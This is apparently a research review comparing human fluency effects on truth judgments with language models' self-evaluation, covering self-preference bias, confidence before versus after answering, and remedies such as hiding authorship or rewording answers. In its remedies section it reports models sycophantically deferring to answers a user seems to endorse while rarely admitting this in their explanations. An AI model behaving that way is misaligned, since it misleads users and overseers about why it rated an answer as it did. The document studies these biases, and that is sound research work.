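How easy a statement is to read can affect whether people judge it true, even when they have nothing to recall. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements about well-known and obscure cities, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. The statements appeared on a white background, some in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly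 more often.

The colour of a sentence has no bearing on where a city is, so this is a clear error, but a small one. The effect size was $d=0.13$, so the averages differed by 13% of a standard deviation. If judgments are normally distributed, an easily read statement would seem truer than a less legible one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if legibility had no effect. Repeating a statement has a stronger effect. In a meta-analysis of 70 studies, Dechêne and colleagues found an effect of 0.49, which corresponds to about 64%. But repetition does more than make a statement easier to read, because a person may also remember having seen the claim and reasonably take that as some evidence.

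*Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) describes similar effects on other judgments, such as how much people like what they see. The effect of ease also seems to depend on comparison. According to the Psychonomic Society's *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?*, Pansky and Goldsmith gave people multiple-choice questions and found that confidence in an answer depended on how easily it came compared with earlier answers in the test. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes a related hypothesis that a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easier to read than those before it.

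### When ease is good evidence

Relying on ease of recall can still be reasonable. Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008), in *Fluency Heuristic*, argue that the speed of recall often reflects facts about the world. For example, a person asked which of two cities is larger might pick the one whose name comes to mind faster. This often works because people hear more about large cities. In four experiments, they found that ease of retrieval can indicate real-world quantities, that people can tell which of two names they retrieve more easily, and that their choices tend to follow this difference, especially when they choose quickly. Choices also followed differences in ease that the researchers had created, so someone could exploit this rule by making one option easier to recall.

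Whether ease of recall is a good cue depends on the question. Quickly recalling "Sydney" gives the right answer when someone asks whether Sydney or Canberra is larger, but the wrong one when they ask which is Australia's capital.

It also depends on where the ease comes from. Suppose 60% of a person's answers are right, and that 80% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones come quickly (the numbers are invented). By Bayes' rule,

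$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{quick})=\frac{0.6\times0.8}{0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.4}=0.75$$

Suppose 75% of a person's quick answers are right, but only a third of their slow ones. A person who is 75% sure of quick answers and 33% sure of slow ones is perfectly calibrated, and would judge their answers less well if they ignored speed. If the person then reads a list that makes every answer come quickly, right or wrong, speed no longer indicates whether an answer is right. If 60% of the answers are still right, the person should be 60% sure of each one. Someone who still trusts quick answers as before will be 75% sure, which is overconfident by 15 points.

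Kelley and Lindsay created roughly this situation, and found that people didn't fully correct for an unusual source of ease. Their result doesn't show that relying on ease is a mistake in ordinary life. Benjamin and colleagues concede the same about their own experiments, since material that is easy to retrieve now is very often easy to retrieve later.

### Agreement among considerations

An answer can also feel right because everything a person thinks of supports it. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes that a person choosing between two options draws a sample of considerations from memory, and that their confidence depends on how consistently those considerations support the chosen option. Koriat compares this to a statistician estimating how likely a new sample is to give the same result. The total amount that comes to mind also contributes separately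 to confidence, as a larger sample does in statistics.

A simple version shows what this implies. Suppose 70% of the considerations that might occur to people favour Sydney as the capital and 30% favour Canberra. Each person draws seven at random and goes with the majority. The chance of answering "Sydney" is

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{7-k}\approx0.87$$

Among the people who answer "Sydney", an average of 74% of the considerations they drew support that answer. Among the 13% who answer "Canberra", an average of 61% support theirs. So the majority is more confident, even though it is wrong. If most considerations pointed to the right answer, the majority would be both more confident and more accurate. This could explain why ratings of the foreign words rose with accuracy on some items and fell on others. Koriat (2024) argues that confidence tracks how reliably a person would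 make the same choice, and tracks accuracy only indirectly.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also use the term "self-consistency" to explain why models are confident in answers that appear in their own turn, but they use it differently from Koriat. In Koriat's theory, the considerations come first and produce both the answer and the confidence, whereas in their explanation the model sees an answer and infers that it must have had good grounds for it. The closest equivalent to Koriat's sample in a language model would be a set of independent answers to the same question, drawn before any of them appears in the context. If only one of four such answers is "Sydney", the model shows little agreement with itself on that answer, however confident it becomes when shown it.

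### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

None of these experiments on ease varied who had supposedly given the answer, but *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) did this with arguments. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. They then evaluated arguments for the same problems that had supposedly come from other people, but one was their own. Among participants who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument.

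When people thought their own argument was someone else's, they were more likely to reject it if it supported an invalid answer than if it supported a valid one. Seeing it as someone else's therefore helped them find its flaws, rather than just making them hostile to it. The wording hadn't changed, so familiarity with it can't easily explain the rejections. But participants also read the argument some time after writing it, so the supposed author may not account for every change of mind.

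In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (Mather, Shafir and Johnson, 2000), people chose between two options and later had to say which features had belonged to which. They tended to attribute the good features to the option they had chosen and the bad ones to the option they had rejected. Ease of recall may contribute, since the features that led to a choice could be the easiest to connect with it afterwards. When Zhuang and colleagues tested language models for this choice-supportive bias, the lists of features remained in the context, so the models' errors didn't come from forgetting.

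### Is predictable text easy text?

A model that rates a finished answer already has the answer in front of it, so it is more like the people reading about Osorno than someone trying to remember a name. If the model rates predictable wording higher, its error looks similar to theirs, because how predictable the wording is, like the colour of the text, can be irrelevant to whether the answer is true.

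But colour has nothing to do with the claim, whereas a text's predictability partly reflects the probability the model assigns to the claim being true. Replacing words with synonyms, as Mahbub and Feng did, is more like changing the colour, but it also made the answers harder for the judges to recognise.

A high token probability isn't an experience of ease, either. Someone who struggles to recall a name takes longer and notices the effort. A standard language model performs the same series of calculations for each token, whether expected or surprising, so it has no extra delay or effort to use as a cue. To rate an answer by its predictability, the model would have to use some internal measure of surprise. G. and Lindsey found an internal signal of this kind, but they didn't test whether it affects judgments of correctness.

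Human research suggests two tests that would allow a closer comparison between people and models. Researchers could repeat Kelley and Lindsay's experiment by placing "Sydney" in an unrelated list of words early in a conversation, then asking for the capital of Australia. The list should make no claim about the answer, unlike the sentence "A subject expert chose option X" in Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment. If the model rates "Sydney" higher after seeing the list, mere exposure has raised its confidence. The second test would put the same answer after either very predictable or very unusual text. If models resemble the people in Pansky and Goldsmith's experiments, they should rate the answer higher after the unusual text. A fixed preference for low perplexity would not produce this difference, as long as the earlier text doesn't change how predictable the answer itself is.

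### When the cue arrives

The cues people use to judge whether they know an answer change as they search their memory. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reports that the familiarity of the question affects the feeling of knowing early on. What comes to mind affects it later, and only if the question is familiar enough to prompt a search. After answering, people may still remember how easily the answer came.

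A language model has no record of how easily it produced an answer unless its context or stored calculations preserve one. When a developer copies the answer into a new conversation, the model may still give it a high probability, but it has to calculate that probability again from the text.

Separating self-evaluation from the original task can help both people and models, but for different reasons. Benjamin and colleagues describe research by Dunlosky and Nelson in which people predicted their recall of word pairs most accurately when they did so well after studying them and saw only the first word. After the delay, the second word no longer comes to mind easily just because they recently saw it, so trying to recall it is a realistic test. In the coding experiment by Khullar and colleagues, models also judged their patches better in a new conversation than when the patches appeared in an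 earlier assistant turn. The new conversation removed the signs that the model had written the patch. Time made no difference, since a model's memory of a patch doesn't fade.

### Wrong answers

In people, ease of recall raises confidence in wrong answers that come readily to mind. Koriat's two students were sure of the wrong letters because they could recall an entire string. Models also overrate wrong answers, but not necessarily for the same reason.

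Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, by contrast, found that placing an answer in the assistant turn also raised the ratings of wrong options that the models had considered very unlikely. If ease were the cause, those ratings should have stayed near zero. It is as if a person who was told "You just said Melbourne" then found Melbourne quite plausible. That would be an effect of ownership, or of trust in one's earlier self, rather than of ease.

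The models in the study by Khullar and colleagues had written the faulty code patches themselves, so familiar wording could have made the patches seem better. But when the models saw the same patches in a new conversation, they separated working from faulty ones almost perfectly. The patches may have been somewhat more predictable in the original conversation, but most of the wording would have been familiar in both, so familiarity alone was not enough to hide the faults.

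Fluency could still affect models' judgments in other settings. Wataoka and colleagues found that several small models favoured predictable answers even when they hadn't written them. This resembles the effect of legibility on people, but the human effect depends on how easy the text is to read, while the models' preference could also reflect what they treat as true.

### Changing the supposed author

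Changing only the supposed author of a text most clearly separates the effect of ease from that of ownership, because the text stays just as familiar. People and models seem to react similarly to this change. The models tested by Kumaran and colleagues and by Chae and colleagues, like the participants in the experiment by Trouche and colleagues, favored the same answer or story ingredients less when another author got the credit.

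The resemblance is limited in two ways. The human experiment used reasoning problems with valid and invalid answers, while the clearest label effects in models come from matters of taste. The experiment also only presented people's own arguments as someone else's. Presenting strangers' arguments as people's own would show whether believing they are the author is enough to produce the effect, as it was for the story ingredients.

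People may judge their own arguments leniently out of pride, or because they think their task is to defend them. A model could learn the same leniency without these motives, by learning to predict text in which people stand by what they have just said. If so, a base model, which has had no chat training, should also show the bias in ordinary dialogue between two named speakers.

Quite different systems may also make similar errors, because any judge that can't check the truth directly has to rely on signs that usually accompany it, such as quick recall, predictable wording or a competent source. These signs can mislead when something other than the truth produces them. A person who has just read "Sydney" in a list and a model that finds "Sydney" in its own turn can then make the same mistake, though the person is responding to ease of recall and the model to the label on the turn.

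## Does having produced an answer distort a model's judgment of whether it knew it?

A model can guess correctly without knowing the answer. In most research on self-evaluation, the model judges whether an answer is correct. Judging whether it knew the answer means judging whether it could reliably have given a correct one. Kadavath and colleagues measured this reliability as the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that are correct. This measure can still mislead, as in an example they credit to the AI researcher Owain Evans, where a model is asked for a composite number (a product of smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. A model that named numbers at random would be right about three quarters of the time, and would seem to know the answer fairly well.

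Seeing an answer should help a model with both judgments, because it gives the model something specific to check. But the answer may also come with signs that the model wrote it, and these can bias the rating.

### What an answer adds

*CALIBER* (2026), a paper about confidence before and after reasoning, treats prospective and retrospective judgments as estimates of different probabilities. Leaving out the reasoning, these are

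$$p_{\text{before}}=P(c=1\mid q)\qquad p_{\text{after}}=P(c=1\mid q,a)$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer, and $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct. If a judge is consistent, its earlier estimate equals the average of its later ones, weighted by how likely it is to give each answer:

$$p_{\text{before}}=\sum_a P(a\mid q)\,P(c=1\mid q,a)$$

If a model gives 70% of its probability to "Canberra", 25% to "Sydney" and 5% to "Melbourne", and these probabilities are calibrated, then before answering it should be 55.5% sure that it will get the question right. After answering, it should be 70% sure if it said "Canberra", 25% if it said "Sydney" and 5% if it said "Melbourne". Over many sampled answers, the ratings made after answering also average 55.5%.

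The ratings given after answering separate right answers from wrong ones much better. Over many questions with this same spread, the model would rate every question 55.5% before answering, so its AUROC would be 0.5, compared with about 0.71 after answering.

Now suppose the model adds 15 points to every rating when it sees the answer as its own. Its average rating rises to 70.5%, though it is still right only 55.5% of the time. A rise in average confidence after answering is therefore a warning sign of bias, but not proof, because the earlier estimate may have been too low.

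An answer in the context can also change what the model is judging. Kadavath and colleagues asked which US state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and their largest model gave a P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, of 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. The increase is appropriate if P(IK) means that the model can answer now, but not if it means that the model knew the answer without the article. Similarly, a model can repeat "Sydney" from its own turn without knowing the capital of Australia.

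Another of their experiments tested how a model's own mistakes affect its estimate of what it can solve. They added hints to school maths problems, and the wrong hints were solutions by their 52-billion-parameter model that had ended in a wrong answer. These hints led to a lower P(IK) than correct hints did, but they still partly misled the model, whereas irrelevant hints lowered its estimate. The prompt called the text "a hint" and didn't say who had written it. The experiment therefore shows that a model's own wrong reasoning can distort its judgment of what it knows, but it doesn't show that this happens because the model wrote the reasoning.

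### Early results on a model's own samples

Kadavath and colleagues had models rate their own samples. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples from the same task, but reasonably calibrated with 20 examples. The answers that the largest model rated above 50% were correct much more often than its answers overall.

Ratings improved further when the model saw several of its samples before judging one of them. The researchers sampled five answers from the model, listed them as "brainstormed ideas" and asked the model whether a particular one was true. In their example, a question about the third US president, the list contains "Thomas Jefferson" twice and "James Monroe", "John Adams" and "George Washington" once each. The extra samples helped on all the short-answer tasks but made less difference for maths solutions and computer programs.

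The list shows the model both alternatives it might otherwise overlook and roughly how often it gives each answer. That frequency is a sign of whether the model knew the answer. Listing each distinct answer only once would show how much of the benefit comes from the alternatives alone.

However, agreement among samples doesn't always show whether a model knows the answer. In another test, Kadavath and colleagues drew 200 answers per question and measured how much they varied. More varied answers to trivia questions tended to mean that the model didn't know the answer. For programming problems, variation became a less reliable sign of this as models grew, because larger models often found several different correct solutions.

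Kadavath and colleagues also had models of different sizes judge one another's answers. Smaller models' samples were easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model was judging. They consider this a sign that a model's own samples lie near its boundary between valid and invalid answers. But a small model's own samples were also easier for it to judge than a large model's, which neither that explanation nor ownership bias predicts. A simpler explanation is that stronger models' mistakes are more plausible. Larger models also judged answers better, even their own.

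These results are from 2022 and are mostly for base models without assistant turns. They show that a model can usefully check an answer it produced, but not whether its rating changes when a chat transcript presents that answer as the model's own.

### Does a model judge itself better than another model can?

If producing an answer gave a model private insight into whether it knew the answer, the model should judge itself better than an equally capable outsider could. Kadavath and colleagues tested this for judgments made before answering, using two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training data. They trained each model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, on trivia questions, then looked at the questions that only one model answered correctly.

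| | Only A was right (650 questions) | Only B was right (826 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was more confident on the questions it alone could answer, but only by about six points. P(IK) therefore probably measured mostly how hard a question was for both models.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with newer models and added a condition in which the judging model sees the answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether a model's answer to an MMLU question was correct. Each model judged its own answers and the other's, either from the question alone or with the full response. The table shows the AUROC values.

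| Judge | Model it judged | Question only | With the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy instead. Seeing only the question, Llama correctly predicted whether its own answer was right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen did so for Llama's answers 78.2% of the time. But Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a judge that always predicted success would do equally well on accuracy, though not on AUROC.

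When the models saw the responses, Qwen was better than Llama at judging even Llama's own answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. Averaging across the two models removes differences in ability. On average, self-judgment scored about 0.01 higher than judgment of the other model without the response, and about 0.02 lower with it. Differences this small could easily be noise in a test with about 3,500 questions. A second pair, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed similarly small differences.

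Seeing the response improved all four judgments, but by less when the response was the judge's own. The average gain was 0.058 for the models' own responses and 0.087 for each other's. For the smaller pair, the gains were 0.054 and 0.077. This difference could arise without any bias toward their own work, because another model may not share the false belief that led to a wrong answer.

These fine-tuned judges are a poor test of ownership bias because each was trained on about 10,000 examples with the correct verdicts. Training would have made a judge stricter if it was initially too lenient with its own answers. Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without fine-tuning. The average AUROC was 0.685 when the models judged their own answers and 0.694 when they judged one another's. Mistral 7B judged its own answers better than any other model's, while Gemma 3 4B judged its own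 worst. These results show no general advantage or large general disadvantage in judging one's own answers. But the prompt identified the author by its model name, which may not indicate to a judge that the answer is its own.

A record of past successes and failures helped most. Qwen3 8B predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.835 after training on its own record, and 0.867 after training on the records of eight models, including its own. The second version had more training examples, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, a model with important private knowledge of itself should gain less from other models' records. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* also concludes, from judgments made before answering, that models rely on a shared mechanism rather than on knowledge specific to each model.

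If a model has so little private knowledge of what it knows, it judges whether it knew an answer mostly by checking the answer in the ordinary way. An outside judge could make the same check without the cue of having written the answer.

### Asking the same model before and after

Kale asked seven models for a percentage before and after they answered the same questions. The results for factual recall are the most relevant here, because answers to maths and logic problems depend more on step-by-step reasoning.

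| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.08 in all seven models, while ECE fell in five, stayed the same in one and rose slightly in one. Most individual changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures, but a rise in AUROC in every model is hard to dismiss. The ratings started from a low level, though. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* reports that before fine-tuning, the prospective confidence that ten models stated was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

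Kale's second prompt states that the model has already answered the problem and refers to "your answer". The later ratings therefore include any effect of ownership, yet they separate right answers from wrong ones better than the earlier ratings do. The experiment never attributes the same answer to someone else, so it can't show whether the ratings would have been better without this cue.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) had two people sort 200 wrong answers by type of error. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had invented facts or misused theorems, their average confidence was 84% before answering and 76% afterwards. Answering therefore didn't inflate their confidence in these cases, although 76% is still far too high for wrong answers.

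That paper also includes 201 questions, written in Marathi, about local events in the Indian state of Maharashtra. On these questions, the models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy both before and after they answered, but it improved. For GPT-5.4, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.29 and AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.58. For Claude, ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.26 and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.62. Attempting an answer seems to have helped the models recognise that they didn't know. The two papers report the same factual-recall figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude, apart from rounding, so this paper isn't independent support for the results in the table.

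Other studies differ on how much having an answer helps in judging whether the model is correct. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate predictor to estimate whether Qwen3 8B would be correct. Its estimates were much better after the model had responded, but they took tens to hundreds of seconds, compared with 25 to 44 milliseconds beforehand. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) trained models to state their confidence first and found about the same AUROC as for methods that estimate confidence after the answer. Training may therefore let a model anticipate much of what it would otherwise learn by answering.

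There is also some evidence that asking for confidence separately from the answer makes models less overconfident. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) asked models to rate their confidence on each question before asking separately for the answer. This reduced overconfidence on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with other ways of asking. Producing an answer might therefore inflate confidence, but the whole procedure changed, so authorship isn't the only possible cause. Lower ratings also don't necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones any better. In the same study, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 gave much the same confidence whatever their accuracy, and only GPT-4o's ratings changed clearly with its accuracy.

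*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, both overestimated how well they would do on tasks such as identifying drawings, but only the people lowered their estimates appropriately afterwards. Someone who had expected 18 correct answers and got 15 would typically estimate about 16 after the task. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* calls the models' failure to adjust a limitation not observed in humans.

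Cash and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Kale's, because Cash's participants estimated a total score, while Kale's models rated one answer at a time. To estimate a total, a model has to combine impressions of many answers. A model that ranks individual answers reasonably well could still get the total wrong, for example by rating every answer 20 points too high.

### When should a model withhold an answer?

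Software can use these ratings to decide when a model should say "I don't know" instead of giving an answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the software passes on only the answers the model rates above 0.65. The model rates its 60 correct answers 0.70, ten wrong answers 0.60, and the other 30 wrong answers 0.30. Users then see all 60 correct answers and no wrong ones.

Ownership bias could raise these ratings evenly or unevenly. In the third column of the table, every rating rises by 0.25. In the fourth, ratings rise by 0.05 for correct answers and 0.25 for wrong ones.

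| | No bias | Even bias | Uneven bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 correct answers | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 10 wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 30 wrong answers | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| ECE | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

With the old threshold of 0.65, users see 70 answers under either kind of bias, and ten of them are wrong. A developer who only counted these errors couldn't tell which kind of bias caused them.

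If the bias is even, raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the ten wrong answers and keeps all the correct ones. If it is uneven, no threshold does this, because the ten wrong answers now have higher ratings than the correct ones. A threshold above 0.75 blocks all 60 correct answers, while any lower threshold lets at least ten wrong answers through. The AUROC falls because the correct answers now outrank only 30 of the 40 wrong ones:

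$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{60\times30}{60\times40}=0.75$$

ECE is a poor guide to this problem. The even bias actually lowers it, because the correct answers had ratings well below 1 to begin with. However, calibration matters if the developer sets the threshold from the cost of errors instead of adjusting it on past answers. If a correct answer is worth one point, a wrong one costs two and withholding costs nothing, the model should answer when

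$$p-2(1-p)>0$$

or when $p$ is above two thirds. That rule earns 60 points without the bias but only 40 with either kind. A developer can regain the lost 20 points by moving the threshold if the bias is even, but not if it is uneven.

The available evidence looks more like the uneven pattern. The coding experiment by Khullar and colleagues shows this most clearly, because AUROC fell when models rated their own patches in formats that implied authorship. In the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, some inserted wrong answers also gained far more than the average, though an even shift could still explain much of the average effect.

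A rating scale with a maximum can turn a uniform bias into an uneven one. Suppose a model would rate a working patch 9 out of 10 and a faulty one 8. If it adds two points to each because it wrote them, both get the maximum of 10, and no threshold can separate them. A finer scale, or one without a fixed maximum, might preserve the difference. This effect could explain some of the fall in AUROC for code, which would make the fall easier to repair than the example suggests.

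### Can seeing the answer help more than ownership hurts?

Kale's results support the view that it can. Models were better at telling right answers from wrong ones after answering, even though the prompt told them that the answers were their own. If the extra time and cost don't matter, it is therefore usually better to ask a model for its judgment after it answers than before.

This doesn't mean that ownership is harmless. The change between the two ratings combines what the model gains from seeing the answer with what it loses because the answer appears to be its own. With $A$ for AUROC,

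$$A_{\text{own}}-A_{\text{before}}=(A_{\text{neutral}}-A_{\text{before}})-(A_{\text{neutral}}-A_{\text{own}})$$

where "neutral" means that the model sees the same answer without any sign of who wrote it. Kale measured the left side, which was between 0.04 and 0.08 for factual recall. A gain of 0.05 could come from 0.05 of useful information and no ownership bias, or from 0.15 of useful information and a loss of 0.10. For code, Khullar and colleagues measured something like the loss, but not the model's confidence before it wrote the patch. The two studies used different tasks and models, so subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless.

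The size of each effect probably depends on the question. An answer helps most when the model can check it, as with many of the code patches. For an obscure fact, the model may only be able to check its answer against the same weak association that produced it. The answer then adds little information, and a cue such as the assistant label could have more influence. But the large gains on the Marathi questions show that an attempted answer can be informative even when the model knows little, perhaps because the answer is vague or implausible.

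The claim that ownership distorts a model's judgment of whether it knew something is an inference. In the experiments on ownership, models judge whether an answer is correct or good, and the comparisons of confidence before and after answering don't vary who wrote the answer. Separate results for the unanswerable questions that Khullar and colleagues constructed might have connected these two lines of research. The inference is reasonable, because a model that overrates a wrong answer will probably also overestimate whether it knew the right one. But the two judgments can differ. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might recognise that its answer "Sydney" is wrong and still claim that it knew the capital, or accept "Canberra" as correct while admitting that it guessed.

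A direct test could measure what a model knows by sampling 30 fresh answers to each question, as Kadavath and colleagues did. The model would estimate how many of the 30 are correct, first from the question alone, then after seeing one of its answers with no author named, and then after seeing the same answer in its own turn of the conversation. If the estimate rises from the second version to the third, ownership has distorted the model's judgment of what it knows, because the 30 answers are the same in both.

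## What reduces the bias?

A remedy can make a model's ratings look better without making them more useful, for instance by lowering all of them and so reducing the ECE. When a judge chooses between its own answer and a rival's, the equivalent mistake is to turn it against its own answers across the board. Let $w$ again be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is the right one, and let $g$ and $h$ be the rates at which it chooses its own answer when that answer is right and when it is wrong. The share of pairs it judges correctly is

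$$wg+(1-w)(1-h)$$

With the invented values $w=0.8$, $g=0.9$ and $h=0.6$, the judge is correct 80% of the time. A remedy that lowers both $g$ and $h$ by 0.2 removes a third of the judge's votes for its own wrong answers, but the judge is then correct only 68% of the time. To make this judge more accurate, a remedy would have to lower $h$ by more than four times as much as $g$.

Roytburg and colleagues traced most apparent self-preference to weak judging, and they warn that current interventions may be correcting noise rather than bias.

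### Hiding the author

The simplest remedy for implied authorship is to start a new conversation, put the question and answer in the user turn, and ask for a rating without naming an author. In the coding experiment by Khullar and colleagues, ratings in this format best separated working patches from faulty ones. There is some doubt about which model gave those ratings, but they are the clearest evidence that a remedy improves the ranking of right over wrong answers. Comparing formats also needs no separate control for weak judging, as long as the same model rates the same patch in each format.

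The calibration gain that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found with the user turn is less reliable. Three of their 18 reductions in expected calibration error (ECE) were not statistically significant, including both reductions for confidence that Llama 3.1 70B stated in words or as a percentage.

Asking for the judgment in a new conversation takes one more request, and the model has to read the material again. For a coding agent, the new conversation must also include any files needed to judge the patch. The exact wording of the request seems to matter little. Khullar and colleagues found that ratings barely changed when they asked the model to judge "fairly" or "objectively", or told it that another model had written the code. It is still safer not to mention the author, since Chae and colleagues found that the label "another language model" lowered scores.

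The main risk is that a model may defer to an answer that a user seems to endorse. The model's explanation is unlikely to reveal this. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) found that only 1.5% of models' explanations mentioned relying on a user's suggestion. A developer can check for deference more directly by putting answers known to be wrong in the user turn and checking how the model rates them.

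### Changing the wording

If a judge favours its own answer because it recognises the wording or finds it familiar, editing the wording should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng tested this on 2,086 multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, then replaced two words in the judge's reason with synonyms, avoiding words from the question. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers kept only consistent verdicts on pairs with exactly one right answer.

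The table gives their results for four more judges. "Correct verdicts" are cases in which the judge chose a rival's right answer over its own wrong one. "Recognition" is how often the judge identified its own answer in a separate test.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
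| GLM-4.5 Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

All four models improved, but three still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mistral improved the most even though it rarely recognised its own answers. This counts against the theory that the edit works by hiding the author, and fits better with an effect of familiarity.

The edit didn't noticeably damage the answers. Thirty annotators compared 500 originals with their edited versions, five people to each pair, and showed no overall preference. But the edit can make a judge reject its own answer when that answer is right. When Mahbub and Feng included those cases, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges, and the changes ranged from −2.80% for DeepSeek-V3 to +5.35% for Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-V3 became less accurate even though it had overrated itself, putting its win rate at 73% when its answer was right in 66%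 of its comparisons. Because its answer was right that often, $h$ had to fall almost twice as far as $g$ just to keep its accuracy the same.

The control by Roytburg and colleagues raises a further problem. They tested three judges on the same reading questions.

| Judge | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | −7.6 |
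| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | +6.5 |

By this measure, two of the three judges had no self-preference. Mahbub and Feng's own control used judges that had written neither answer. It shows that a judge is more sensitive to edits of its own text, but not that the judge unfairly favoured that text before the edits.

For code, another model restyled the judge's faulty programs without changing what they did. Llama 3.3 70B then chose GPT-3.5's correct programs over its own faulty ones 54.5% of the time, up from 22.7%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate did not change against three of its six rivals. Some comparisons probably included very few programs, since a rise from 66.7% to 83.3% would fit a change from four to five programs out of six.

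### When the content gives the answer away

More rewriting doesn't necessarily help, since self-preference rose when the judge paraphrased its rival's answer. If two answers name Sydney and Canberra as Australia's capital, rewriting their explanations leaves those claims unchanged, and a judge that believes the capital is Sydney will still choose that answer. The judge can also infer from the claim which answer is probably its own. Mahbub and Feng conclude that removing self-preference completely would require separating the judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct.

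That conclusion depends on counting every vote for the judge's own answer as self-preference, including votes that come from a false belief. Rewording the answers can't correct such a belief, and rewording that hid the claim would leave nothing to judge. Rewording can remove any extra credit for style, but having a third model rewrite both answers makes more sense for that purpose than rewriting one in the judge's style. Mahbub and Feng left the effect of editing both answers to future work.

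Yang and colleagues changed how the judge compared answers, without rewording the answers themselves. They suspected that a familiar style could raise a judge's opinion of everything about an answer, so they had the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won most of these five comparisons won overall.

Across four models that had favoured their own answers, this reduced the measured bias by 31.5% on average. Much of that reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The other three must have averaged a reduction of only about 19%, or about 10% if Yang and colleagues averaged the biases before calculating the percentage. By contrast, asking the judges to explain their reasoning before the verdict sometimes increased the bias slightly.

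It's unclear how much of the reduction comes from splitting up the verdict. Yang and colleagues say the original method scores each answer separately, but they had measured the bias by asking for a direct choice between two answers. If they compared against separate scores, the switch to direct choices could explain part of the change. One of the four models, Gemma 3 12B, had also failed their test of whether a model judges well enough for its bias to be meaningful.

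The paper reports that the models remained about as good at picking the better answer when the difference in quality was large, but it gives no figures. This test can't show whether the models got better at close decisions. The method needs no retraining, but the judge has to produce more text for each pair of answers.

### Rating the alternatives too

A model that sees only "Sydney" as a proposed capital of Australia may rate it highly without considering how highly it would rate "Canberra". Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, describe a related problem, suggestibility, in which a model becomes more confident in a claim because the claim is in its context. In their example, a model that doesn't know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born might give 60% confidence to 1980 in one prompt and 60% to 1990 in another.

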